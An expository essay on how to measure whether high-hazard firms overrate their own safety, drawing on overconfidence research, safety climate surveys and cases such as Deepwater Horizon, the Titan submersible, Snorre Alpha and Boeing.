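# Measuring organizational overconfidence about safety in high-hazard technology firms

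## What it means for an organization to overrate its own safety

An organization is overconfident about safety when it systematically believes it is safer than the evidence supports. In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. In its proxy statement on that year, the company wrote that, by two statistical measures, "we recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It then had to explain that sentence to the US securities regulator (Transocean, 2011).

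Research on overconfidence about safety focuses mainly on high-hazard firms, whose failures are rare but can kill many people or cause large-scale damage. These firms include operators of nuclear plants, spacecraft, airliners and oil rigs, and more recently the companies that build frontier AI.

The definition compares the risk an organization believes it runs with the actual risk, and an observer has to measure each separately. A driller that expects one blowout in every 10,000 wells when the true rate is one in 1,000 underrates the risk tenfold. The comparison works only if both figures refer to the same kind of event and the same exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which the event could have occurred. The definition also requires the error to be systematic, so most of a series of estimates must understate the risk, not just one.

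By this standard, the Transocean sentence does not by itself show that the company was overconfident about blowouts. It described two fleet-wide rates, one for recordable incidents and one for potential severity, and it may have been accurate. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, objected that the statistics did not account for the 11 deaths. The regulator's staff asked how the company calculated the rates and how the Deepwater Horizon compared with its roughly 120 other rigs. But neither rate was an estimate of the chance of a blowout. To show overconfidence, an investigator would have to find out how likely Transocean's managers thought a blowout was before April 2010, and how likely the evidence available then suggested it was.

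### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" to mean three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated them, and a firm can make a version of each.

*Overestimation* means thinking one's own performance is better than it is, as when a student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but got three. A firm overestimates its safety if it expects a serious leak once in fifty years at a plant where the true rate is once in ten years.

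*Overplacement* means wrongly thinking oneself better than others. An airline shows overplacement if it believes it is the safest in its region when half the region's airlines have lower accident rates.

*Overprecision* means being too sure that one's belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, fewer than half of the ranges do. A firm is overprecise if it says the yearly risk is between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11,000 when the data cannot rule out 1 in 500.

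A comparison with rivals needs a correction, because some firms that think themselves safer really are. Moore and Healy measure overplacement as

(E[X_i] − E[X_j]) − (x_i − x_j)

Here E[X_i] and E[X_j] are the scores a person expects for herself and for someone else, and x_i and x_j are the actual scores. The formula subtracts the person's actual lead from the lead she thinks she has. An airline that correctly believes its accident rate is half its rival's scores zero.

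The three errors need not occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 short quizzes each, some easy and some very hard. On the hard ones the students averaged 0.71 correct answers out of ten and thought they had 1.50, yet they also tended to believe that they had done worse than others. On the easy ones they averaged 8.86, guessed 8.64, and believed that they had beaten other people. The explanation offered is statistical. People have imperfect information about their own performance, so their estimate falls somewhere between what they expected beforehand and what they observed:

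estimate = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × observed signal, with α between 0 and 1

The noisier people's information is, the more they rely on their prior expectations. They have worse information about others than about themselves, so their estimates of others stay even closer to those expectations.

Moore and Healy tested this on students and trivia, so applying it to companies is an inference. If it holds, a firm whose operation is more dangerous than its managers expected will tend to overrate its safety because the managers have little evidence and rely on their expectations, even if nobody there is vain or under pressure. The same managers may overrate their competitors' safety even more, and so think their own firm is less safe than average. A survey question about whether a company leads its industry on safety is therefore a poor test of whether it overestimates its own safety.

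Overprecision can turn into overestimation when the event is rare. Suppose a firm's risk model gives a yearly accident probability of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the true probability is 1 in 100. The firm should then act on a probability of 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 920. Managers who treat the model as certain understate the risk by a factor of about eleven, even though the model is probably right.

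### Whose belief, and where to read it

"What the firm believes" is shorthand for the beliefs its members hold and act on, and those members disagree. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter in the US scientific advisory body's study of offshore oil and gas, describes separate subcultures among executives, middle managers, engineers and frontline workers. In staff surveys, senior executives consistently rate the safety culture (the shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organization treats risk) as stronger than the people below them do. For predicting harm, the beliefs of the people with authority to proceed or stop matter most, because their decisions determine the exposure. If engineers three levels down are more pessimistic, their view should be reported separately, because averaging it in would hide the disagreement.

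Four kinds of evidence bear on these beliefs.

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest evidence of what a company believes about its own safety. A company writes them for investors, customers and regulators and has reason to sound safe whatever its managers think, so a statement taken alone may be marketing.

Internal risk estimates come closest to a number that an observer can check. They usually take the form of a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists accident sequences, gives each a probability and adds up the probabilities. But the assessment may not reflect what anyone believes, for example if a contractor produced it to satisfy a licensing rule and the managers who approve operations never used it.

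In private interviews or anonymous questionnaires, staff and managers may express doubts that official documents leave out, if they feel free to talk.

The last kind of evidence is conduct, which includes how much safety margin a firm keeps, what it spends on maintenance, and whether it goes ahead when a warning appears. Safe conduct costs money, which makes it harder to fake. According to the National Academies, workers also infer how much safety matters from the choices managers make between safety and production, whatever the formal policy. But conduct has more than one explanation. A thin margin may mean that managers think the danger is small, or that they know it is large and accept the risk.

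Transocean's pay decisions show its conduct and statements becoming inconsistent over time. According to the regulator's letter, the company's compensation committee refused bonuses in 2008 and 2009 because of fatalities in those years, but awarded them for 2010 based on the safety measures. The regulator's staff asked the company to explain both decisions.

OceanGate is a sharper case. Its submersible Titan imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. Newswav's *Titan sub disaster report latest* quotes US Coast Guard investigators, who found "glaring disparities" between the company's written safety procedures and its actual practice. The investigators also found that the company fired staff to discourage others from raising concerns, so employees' silence there is no evidence of confidence. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical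 of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that the chief executive, Stockton Rush, had received repeated warnings about the vessel. Rush kept diving in it despite these warnings. Observers who saw only the written procedures, only the warnings or only the dive schedule would each have reached a different conclusion about what OceanGate believed.

### Why the facts are hard to establish

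Measuring overconfidence also requires knowing the true level of risk, which accident records reveal slowly. The National Academies describe feedback on safety as discontinuous and indirect, because accidents and even near misses are infrequent and people find it hard to know which mistakes they could have made but did not.

A clean record can prove little about a firm's safety when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a firm believes that its yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 1 in 100. The probability of 20 years without a catastrophe is then 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%, compared with 99.8% if the firm were right. Twenty clean years are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the firm's figure as under the true one. An outsider who initially considered the two figures equally likely should end up about 55% confident in the firm's. Ruling out a rate of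 1 in 100 at the usual 5% level would take roughly 300 clean years.

Each of those 20 years without an accident feels like confirmation to managers inside the firm, and the record contains nothing to correct them. Observers must rely on indirect evidence, such as pooled records from many similar firms, component tests, or minor failures, each of which introduces its own errors. The Space Shuttle is a rare exception because it flew often enough to compare predictions with outcomes.

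### Accepted risk, dishonesty and bad luck

The same accident fits at least four accounts of what came before it, so a disaster alone doesn't show that the organization was overconfident. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, complains that stories of a downfall through overconfidence rarely include an assessment of that overconfidence made before the fact. The accounts differ mostly in what the people who made the decision privately estimated before the outcome.

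| Account | Private estimate of the risk | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Lower than the evidence supported | Internal figures and decisions both rest on the low estimate, although contrary evidence was available |
| Accepted risk | About right | A dated record states the danger and the decision to go ahead |
| Dishonesty | Higher than the public figure | Internal and public estimates of the same risk differ |
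| Bad luck | About right, and low | Across many comparable operations, accidents occur about as often as predicted |

Risky conduct alone is not enough to distinguish overconfidence from risk tolerance, the first two rows. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes this point about young people, who seem to take more risks than their elders but may just be more tolerant of risk. Likewise, a company that drills in deep water for a large profit may understand the danger and accept it. Bad luck is the hardest explanation to test with a single accident, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 does sometimes happen.

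The accounts can also be true together, as in the case of OceanGate. Divernet's *Reckless disregard for safety report slams Titan pilot Rush* quotes the Coast Guard's report describing Rush as "seemingly using inflated numbers" to bolster the perceived safety of the final hull, which is evidence of dishonesty. But Rush was piloting the Titan when it imploded, and he probably would not have boarded if he had expected the hull to fail on that dive.

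The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, in its *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026), found that nobody had validated the properties of the carbon-fibre cylinder in Titan's hull as built, so OceanGate did not know how long the hull would survive repeated dives to the depth of the Titanic. The company relied partly on sensors that recorded strain and sound in the hull. According to FOX 13's *NTSB releases final report on Titan submersible implosion*, the hull was damaged after dive 80 and deteriorated further after dive 82. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) listed OceanGate's flawed analysis of its sensor data among the safety issues.

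Overconfidence, together with some deception of customers, is the most natural reading of all this. But Rush may have thought the danger considerable and accepted it for himself. His presence on board doesn't settle the question, whereas a numerical estimate of the risk that he wrote down before the dive would.

Organizations can also underrate their own safety. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimate unlikely dangers, such as being hurt in a terrorist attack or dying in the coming year, and the students they tested underrated themselves on easy quizzes. A firm with a very safe operation might likewise think it more dangerous than it is, and spend money on a remote hazard when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. A fair method must be able to detect this error, and a study only of firms that have had disasters will almost certainly miss it.

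### The chief executive's stock options as a shortcut

Finding out what people inside a firm believe takes a long time, but financial economists can estimate a chief executive's confidence using only published data. Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Researchers argue that because most of a chief executive's wealth and career already depends on the company, a rational chief executive should cash in profitable options as soon as the rules allow. They treat those who keep their options longer as overconfident about the company's future.

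In *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018) used this measure to test the hypothesis that firms with overconfident chief executives have fewer accidents. Overconfident executives overrate the returns on investment and so spend more on equipment and research. Because new machines tend to be safer than old ones, this spending might also reduce accidents. The researchers acknowledge that one might expect the opposite, since a person who underestimates risk could neglect safety.

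Banerjee and colleagues studied US companies from 1992 to 2015. In their main test, they classified chief executives as overconfident once they had at least twice held options that were, on average, at least 67% "in the money", meaning far above the point where exercising them becomes profitable. They then compared accident counts among firms in the same industry and year, adjusting for size, debt, spending and the executive's age and tenure, over 20,705 yearly observations. They report about 2.4% fewer accidents under overconfident chief executives, and about 4.4% fewer in accident-prone industries. In other industries, this measure showed no significant difference.

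The direction of the result stays the same under several changes of method, including a measure built from newspaper descriptions of executives as "confident" or "cautious", but its size varies. A model designed for counts gives a coefficient of −0.81, which implies about 55% fewer accidents. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Formal tests in the study support investment as the channel, yet in the main regression firms with higher capital spending relative to sales had more accidents. Firms with a lot of plant may simply have more places for accidents to happen, but the explanation based on new machinery still has little direct support.

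*Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) finds the opposite, reporting higher injury rates under overconfident chief executives, which it attributes to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The effect was stronger where headquarters held more of the decision rights and weaker where unions had a stronger presence. Because the two studies conflict, it remains unsettled whether CEO overconfidence is associated with better or worse workplace safety.

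The option measure may also capture something other than overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) used personality assessments of 67 people who later ran public companies. The measure classified nine of them as overconfident, and those nine scored lower on general talent and openness to criticism, among other traits. That fits some psychological accounts of overconfidence, but nine is a small sample, and Kaplan and colleagues note that holding options may also be a rational response to private information or constraints on pay. *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?* (Hill, Kern and White, 2014) compared seven indirect measures of executive overconfidence across 94 large firms and found a significant correlation in only six of the 21 pairs. The option measure's strongest correlation, 0.55, was with recent shareholder returns,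 so it may partly reflect recent gains in the share price.

Even a perfect measure of the trait would leave out one side of the gap, the firm's belief about its own safety. An executive's decision to hold options reflects a view about the share price, not about how often a boiler will burst. It is also one person's view, and engineers, plant managers and the board may see the hazard differently. In the mechanism that Banerjee and colleagues propose, an executive who is too hopeful about profits buys new equipment, and fewer workers get hurt as a side effect. The firm's forecast of its accident rate could be too low, too high or exactly right throughout, and the data would not show which, because the study never records what anyone at these companies thought that rate was.

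## Safety culture surveys and the gap between managers and frontline staff

The most direct way to learn what people in a firm believe about its safety is to ask them, and researchers usually do this with a safety climate survey. This is a questionnaire given at one point in time, in which staff say how the firm treats safety. It measures what staff believe, but finding out whether they are right is harder.

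### From answers to a score

The items in safety culture surveys are short statements about everyday work. Prevent's *Survey on safety culture*, a Swedish questionnaire, includes "I have enough time to work safely" and "When we see someone taking risks at work, we tell them". People usually mark how far they agree on a five- or seven-point scale.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, applied this procedure across nearly the whole US nuclear industry. Two worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that owns the survey data. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 nuclear sites received an invitation to take the survey. Of the 6,333 invited, 48% replied and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site.

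Respondents rated 110 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or marked that they did not know. One statement read "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers then dropped statements that repeated others, that many people could not answer, or that had little in common with the rest. The remaining 60 fell into nine groups, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. A site's score is the average of its respondents' answers.

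Instead of averaging scores, some hospital researchers count the share of "problematic" answers, meaning answers inconsistent with a good safety climate. For example, a nurse's answer is problematic if she agrees that she would suffer for admitting a mistake. This method makes a worried minority easier to see than an average does.

Averaging makes sense only if people at the same site answer more alike than people at different sites. Researchers check this with F, the variation between sites divided by the variation within them, scaled so that F is about 1 when the sites do not really differ. With k respondents per site,

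ICC(1) = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

ICC(2) = (F − 1) / F

ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between sites. ICC(2) is the reliability of the site averages, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

Morrow and colleagues report an F of 3.71 for the overall score, which gives an ICC(2) of 0.73, so the site averages were reliable enough to compare. But with 46 people per site, ICC(1) is only about 0.06, which means roughly 94% of the variation came from differences among people at the same plant or from random error. The averages were still reliable because each combined many answers.

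Comparisons between sites also have to allow for sampling error. The study's figures suggest that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.79, which makes an average from 46 people uncertain by about 0.23 points either way. Two plants must differ by about a third of a point before the difference is clear. The survey can probably separate the best plants from the worst, but it can't rank the ones in the middle.

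### What a high score can mean

The average across the nuclear sites was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree" that safety was in good order. Either American nuclear plants treated safety well or their staff wrongly thought so. A crew that always puts safety first will agree with a statement to that effect, and so will a crew that has stopped noticing its own shortcuts. In simplified form,

score = actual safety + shared misjudgment + random error

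A survey score reflects both actual safety and overconfidence, among other things, and the survey alone cannot separate them. Researchers can compare scores with accident records, and if high-scoring sites have fewer accidents, the scores at least partly reflect actual safety. But that comparison cannot reveal a misjudgment common to every site. If staff at all 63 plants had overrated their safety by exactly one point, every correlation in the study would be the same. Morrow and colleagues point out that there is no agreed score at which a safety culture counts as healthy.

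Agreement with statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relation to how the plants performed. Morrow and colleagues think people answer more favorably about their own attitudes than about their coworkers or employer.

Low scores are ambiguous too. *RNNP*, a survey by Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, recorded worsening views of safety culture in 2017 while indicators of major accident risk improved. When the regulator followed up with interviews, more employees were unsure whether recent changes had unintentionally increased the risk. They may have noticed a decline before it showed in the indicators, or they may have become more worried while the danger was falling. Serious injuries had also risen, which gives the workers' view some support.

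### How well scores predict failures

Morrow and colleagues summarize three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organization's safety climate and its safety outcomes across six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and injury rates across 11 studies. Both figures are corrected for unreliable measurement, which makes them stronger than the raw correlations. Clarke (2006) found correlations between safety climate and accident involvement of 0.22 in size across 25 retrospective studies and 0.35 across six prospective ones.

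Together these results imply that climate accounts for 5–15% of the variation in accident and injury rates, which makes a survey score a weak predictor of a single site's record. If the correlation is −0.3 and scores and accident rates both follow a bell curve, a site with an above-average score has about a 60% chance of a better-than-average accident record, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

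Correlations with safe behavior are higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but in those studies employees reported their own behavior. Employees who overrate the firm's safety may also overrate their own habits, which would inflate the correlation. The more recent *Enhancing hospital safety* reports a coefficient of 0.62 between safety climate and safety performance but cautions that nobody has definitively established that climate is the cause.

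Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt may rate safety lower, so in a survey taken after an accident, low ratings can look like a cause of the accident when they are a result of it. Clarke's prospective studies avoid this problem by surveying staff first, and their correlation was no weaker, though there were only six of them.

Three further studies that followed firms over time gave mixed results. Zohar (2000) found that the climate in work groups at one manufacturer predicted minor injuries over five months. Neal and Griffin (2006) tracked staff for five years and found that safe behavior predicted the next year's accidents, but climate did not directly predict them. Mearns and colleagues (2003) studied 13 offshore installations and found correlations that were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

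Morrow and colleagues compared the 2010 nuclear scores with 11 outcomes from the same year and from 2011. These are some of the correlations, with an asterisk where the study counts the result as statistically significant:

| Outcome at the site | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with culture-related causes | −0.39* | −0.20 |
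| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Nearly all the correlations have the expected sign, but only three of the 11 outcomes had a significant correlation in both years. With 63 sites, each estimate is also imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 2011 correlation with emergency shutdowns runs from about −0.49 to −0.02.

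Even the 2011 correlations are not a clean test of prediction, because they do not adjust for each plant's earlier record. A plant with trouble in 2010 may simply have had more in 2011, and its staff would have known about the earlier trouble when they filled in the survey. The outcomes are also warning signs rather than reactor accidents, which are too rare to test. The study provides reasonable evidence that scores contain some information about which plants run better, but no evidence about whether the industry as a whole judges its risk correctly.

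### Snorre Alpha

Staff on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea, answered a safety culture survey in 2003. The platform came close to disaster the next year, and a researcher then compared the staff's answers with what investigators found.

On November 28, 2004, the crew was pulling pipe out of a damaged well to prepare it for a new branch. The pipe acted like a piston and drew gas up from the reservoir. According to the operator, Equinor (2005), then named Statoil, the gas escaped through a worn section of the well's casing and came out at the seabed.

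According to Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, early in the evening the gas on the platform reached 60% of the lowest concentration that can explode, and later the crew saw the sea "boiling" with it. They shut down the main power to avoid igniting the gas, but this also cut power to the pumps they needed to force heavy mud into the well. Helicopters took most of the 216 people off, and the 35 who stayed restarted the generators despite the danger. Because supply ships could not approach, they mixed a last batch of extra-heavy mud on board. They brought the well under control the next morning, and nobody died in the accident.

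The regulator called the Snorre A blowout one of the most serious incidents on the Norwegian continental shelf and wrote that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident. It found 28 regulatory breaches. Staff had not followed governing documents, had assessed risks poorly and breached well barrier requirements, and managers had been too little involved. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* quotes Statoil's own inquiry, which blamed "inadequate planning and appreciation of the risk". Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarizes a deeper analysis, which concluded that the Snorre organization had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, and did not understand risky operations well enough.

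Antonsen (2009) compared these findings with the 2003 survey. The survey gave a favorable picture where the investigations found weakness. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes this as an inverse relationship. Antonsen argued that the investigations deserved more trust because an organization looks harder for faults after an incident than during a routine assessment.

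The mismatch has at least three other possible explanations. One is that the culture changed after the survey. Statoil had taken over the platform only in January 2003, and in its analysis it blamed later problems partly on organizational changes that people did not understand. But the earliest breach dated from more than a year before the blowout, close to the time of the survey. The platform's chief safety delegate, Anders Lothe, also said that successive owners had run Snorre Alpha very hard with too little maintenance. A decline after the survey is therefore unlikely to explain the whole mismatch.

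The survey may also have described its respondents accurately. Of the 28 breaches, 21 arose during planning on land, where workers on the platform might not have seen them. The regulator praised the commitment of those who stayed aboard. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform and blame a culture of business performance that had extended to safety-critical work. A survey can therefore describe a capable crew accurately and still miss the danger that others have created for it.

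Investigators who know that a well blew out look for failings. They might also have found many breaches on a platform where nothing happened, but nobody made that comparison. The case shows that a favorable survey can precede a near-disaster, but not that favorable scores make one more likely.

In its November 2005 response, Statoil said it had reviewed other parts of its organization and found no similar weaknesses. After a later well control incident on the rig Songa Endurance, Havtil found breaches that largely matched those on Snorre Alpha and, in 2010, on another platform, Gullfaks C. Either the 2005 review missed weaknesses elsewhere or they developed afterward.

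### When a second method contradicts the questionnaire

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated Antonsen's comparison at a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. In September 2013 the squadron's staff completed a survey covering 28 topics. For each topic, they chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace, rather than using an agreement scale. They did not know which description stood for the most "mature" safety culture. A few weeks later, a helicopter taxiing after a training mission struck a light post with its rotor blades.

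The survey had suggested an open squadron, with half the respondents saying they routinely shared their mistakes. The investigation found that the copilot had noticed the light post and decided not to mention it. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey predicted outcomes inversely, but one accident is weak support for this. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied, the accident involved a single crew, and the researchers had to judge which level of maturity each finding represented. For example, they classed a copilot's irritation with a ground marshaller at the lowest level. The survey also contained a relevant warning, as the most common answer to one question about learning, chosen by 39%, was that nothing changes after a safety report. Investigators found that a similar accident had happened three years earlier.

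A Norwegian railway study offers better evidence of how questionnaires go wrong, because the same team also interviewed staff. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes two assessments of the Norwegian National Rail Administration that the consultancy DNV carried out in 2010 and 2011. The response rates were high, at 74% and nearly 80%, and the team conducted more than 200 interviews.

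Employees rated the organization highly on incident reporting in the questionnaires, but in the interviews they said they reported technical faults and other organizations' errors, not their own or their colleagues' mistakes. They feared punishment and thought it wrong to report a coworker. Both sets of answers could be sincere, since people who often reported broken equipment might well say that reporting worked.

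Managers also gave significantly higher marks when a question contained the word "safety" than when it covered a related subject without the word. One manager told the team that when they saw the word, "our organisational reflexes kick in". Staff had mostly described threats to safety as coming from outside the organization. Then, as DNV was finishing the first round of interviews, empty freight cars ran away from a shunting yard into the port of Oslo, and three people died. A simple misunderstanding triggered the accident, but it also had a range of organizational causes.

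By the second assessment, scores had risen on nearly every subject. But apart from some managers, most interviewees struggled to name any change in daily work that would explain the rise. The rail administration had concentrated on learning from incidents, yet scores for learning rose no more than the others. DNV concluded that staff were responding to management's greater attention to safety. The interviewers who made this judgment had formed their view of the organization early, but the similar rise across subjects supports it. A safety campaign can apparently improve survey scores before it improves safety, so a rising trend is poor evidence that a firm has become safer.

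### The gap between levels

Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, surveyed a random sample of staff at 92 hospitals between March 2004 and May 2005 and received 18,361 responses. Frontline workers gave problematic answers 4.8 percentage points more often than senior managers did, or 1.4 times as often. Supervisors gave them 3.1 points more often than senior managers.

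The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level* reports that 12.4% of senior managers' answers to the 38-question survey were problematic, compared with 17.6% of frontline staff's. The gap was much wider on fear of blame or punishment for a mistake, which 18.8% of senior managers and 33.8% of frontline staff reported. Yet about 30% of respondents had encountered unsafe care, and this share hardly varied by level.

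The agency also reports that hospitals with the largest gaps tended to have the worst safety climates. This pattern may be partly arithmetic. Most hospital staff are not senior managers, so a high share of problematic answers from the frontline both worsens the hospital's overall figure and widens its gap.

*Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer and colleagues, 2009) compared a 2004 safety climate survey at 91 hospitals with Medicare records from 2005 to find out whether senior managers or frontline staff had the more accurate view. The records supplied patient safety indicators, which are signs of possible harm to patients during care. Hospitals where frontline staff saw a better safety climate had a lower risk of these events, but senior managers' views did not predict the risk.

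This is the most direct evidence in this literature that the frontline knows more, and the survey came before the outcome. But managers' answers may have failed to predict the outcome because a hospital has few senior managers, which makes their average noisy. If the nuclear ICC(1) of 0.06 also applied here, an average of 46 people would have a reliability of 0.73, and an average of eight people would have a reliability of about 0.32. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.26 in the larger group and 0.17 in the smaller, even if both groups were equally well informed. A significant result for one group and a nonsignificant result for the other do not by themselves show that the groups differ.

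Frontline pessimism about safety still deserves attention. Staff at BP's Texas City refinery expressed it in a survey before the 2005 explosion there.

### A gap index

A simple index of the disagreement is

G = p_F − p_M

where p_F is the share of problematic answers from frontline staff and p_M the share from senior managers. A positive G means that managers see a safer organization than the frontline does. In the 92 hospitals, G was 17.6 − 12.4, or 5.2 points, before statistical adjustment.

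For a single question, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

G ± 1.96 × √[ p_F(1 − p_F)/n_F + p_M(1 − p_M)/n_M ]

with n_F and n_M the numbers of people who answered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical company asks whether staff can stop a job without suffering for it. Of 240 frontline workers, 72 say no, which is 30%. Of 25 senior managers, 4 say no, which is 16%. G is 14 points, and the interval is 14 ± 15.5, or from −1.5 to 29.5. With so few managers the formula is crude, and Newcombe's method, which handles small counts better, gives about −5 to 25. Either way, a gap nearly three times the one in the hospitals could be chance.

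Doubling the number of frontline workers surveyed to 480 narrows the margin of error on the gap only from 15.5 to 14.9 points, while doubling the managers to 50 narrows it to 11.7. If the company has only 25 senior managers and all of them answer, their 16% is exact for that day, but one manager changing her answer would still move it by four points. Small firms should therefore repeat the survey or pool several rounds before drawing firm conclusions from a gap.

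When a survey has many questions, an analyst should first calculate each person's share of problematic answers and then compare the average shares for managers and frontline staff. Treating 38 answers from one manager as 38 independent observations would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

The index measures disagreement about safety, which can have causes other than overconfidence. G is zero when managers and workers are equally well informed, but also when they are equally overconfident. At the rail administration, many managers and employees took safety for granted, so a gap index might have shown little sign of a problem.

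### The expert panel on Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety management. The resulting Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, appeared in 2024. The panel, which the FAA selected, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, from line workers to senior executives and a board member.

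The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Boeing's chairman had told shareholders in 2023 that "safety remains paramount", but many employees did not know about the company's safety culture program, and employees in all kinds of roles doubted that the safety initiatives would last. Boeing preferred staff to report concerns through an online portal named Speak Up, but staff distrusted its promise of anonymity. Most preferred to tell their manager, although managers might have to investigate complaints from within their own reporting line.

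Some findings bear on whether Boeing had good grounds for confidence. The company counted how many employees had completed its safety training but did not measure what they had learned. It had also taken steps to protect the independence of employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf as engineers, but supplied no data when the panel asked for evidence that these steps worked. The report also quotes Boeing's 2009 comments on a possible rule requiring manufacturers to have a formal safety management system. Boeing expected the actual benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". It stated this belief nine years before the first crash, though it also had a commercial reason to resist a new rule.

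The panel did not quantify the disconnect. It used mostly qualitative methods, and confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report, so readers can't calculate a gap index. Some interviewees said that Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The opposite bias is also possible, because serious quality problems at Boeing became public during the review and, as the report acknowledges, increased the panel's concern.

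Much of the disconnect also concerned knowledge of programs and trust in reporting channels. An employee who has never heard of the company's five-part safety culture model may judge the risk of a faulty aircraft as accurately as any executive. The report is good evidence that management's view of its safety program did not match what staff experienced, but weaker evidence of how far anyone at Boeing underestimated the chance of an accident.

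### Why the two groups might differ

Managers and frontline staff may have different information. Workers see shortcuts on the night shift that may not appear in the monthly summary managers read. The hospital results partly support this explanation. Among nurses, 11.5% of senior managers' answers were problematic, compared with 19.1% of frontline answers, but among physicians the figures were 16.1% and 17.0%. The researchers suggest that the gap is small for physicians because most of those who become managers continue to treat patients. But senior managers had encountered unsafe care about as often as anyone else, so ignorance of problems can't explain the whole gap. A firm could test this explanation by giving a random half of its managers a detailed summary of recent incidents before the survey. If their answers move toward those of frontline staff, information accounts for at least part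 of the gap.

Different jobs can also lead people to judge different things. When asked whether the firm takes safety seriously, a director may think of the budget she approved, while an operator may think of the pump nobody has fixed. The difference does not always follow rank. In *Patient Safety Climate*, Nelson, Stone and colleagues (2011) compared two specialist roles at 149 California hospitals and found that infection preventionists rated senior management's engagement slightly higher than quality directors did (21.4 against 20.4). To isolate the effect of the job, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same described event, such as a crew restarting a unit with one alarm out of service. They can also follow people through promotion. If a supervisor's ratings improve within months after she becomes a manager, while her old colleagues' ratings stay the same, the new job has probably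 changed how she judges safety.

Fear tends to hide a gap between managers and frontline staff, because workers who expect punishment may give favorable answers or none at all. Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Safety climate in hospitals*, surveyed 713 nurses and midwives in Austria and found that many skipped the questions on leadership and on the handling of adverse events. Those questions also received the lowest ratings. Some respondents may have skipped them out of caution, but others may not have known the answer.

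A list experiment can estimate how much staff hold back in surveys out of fear. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them, not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have kept quiet about a safety problem because I feared the consequences". In an invented example, if the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% have kept quiet. If only 12% admit it when asked directly, another 18% of staff probably hid it out of fear. The method needs many people. With 200 in each half and a typical spread of answers, the estimate is uncertain by about 20 points either way, and with 2,000 in each half by about 6.

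The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. In the nuclear survey 52% of those invited did not respond, and in the helicopter squadron 59%. If 48% of staff respond and 20% of their answers to a question are problematic, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10%, if no one else had a problem, to 62%, if everyone else did. Disillusioned workers may ignore the survey because they think nothing will change, or they may be the keenest to fill it in. An outside interviewer can check for such differences by asking a random sample of those who did not reply a few of the same questions.

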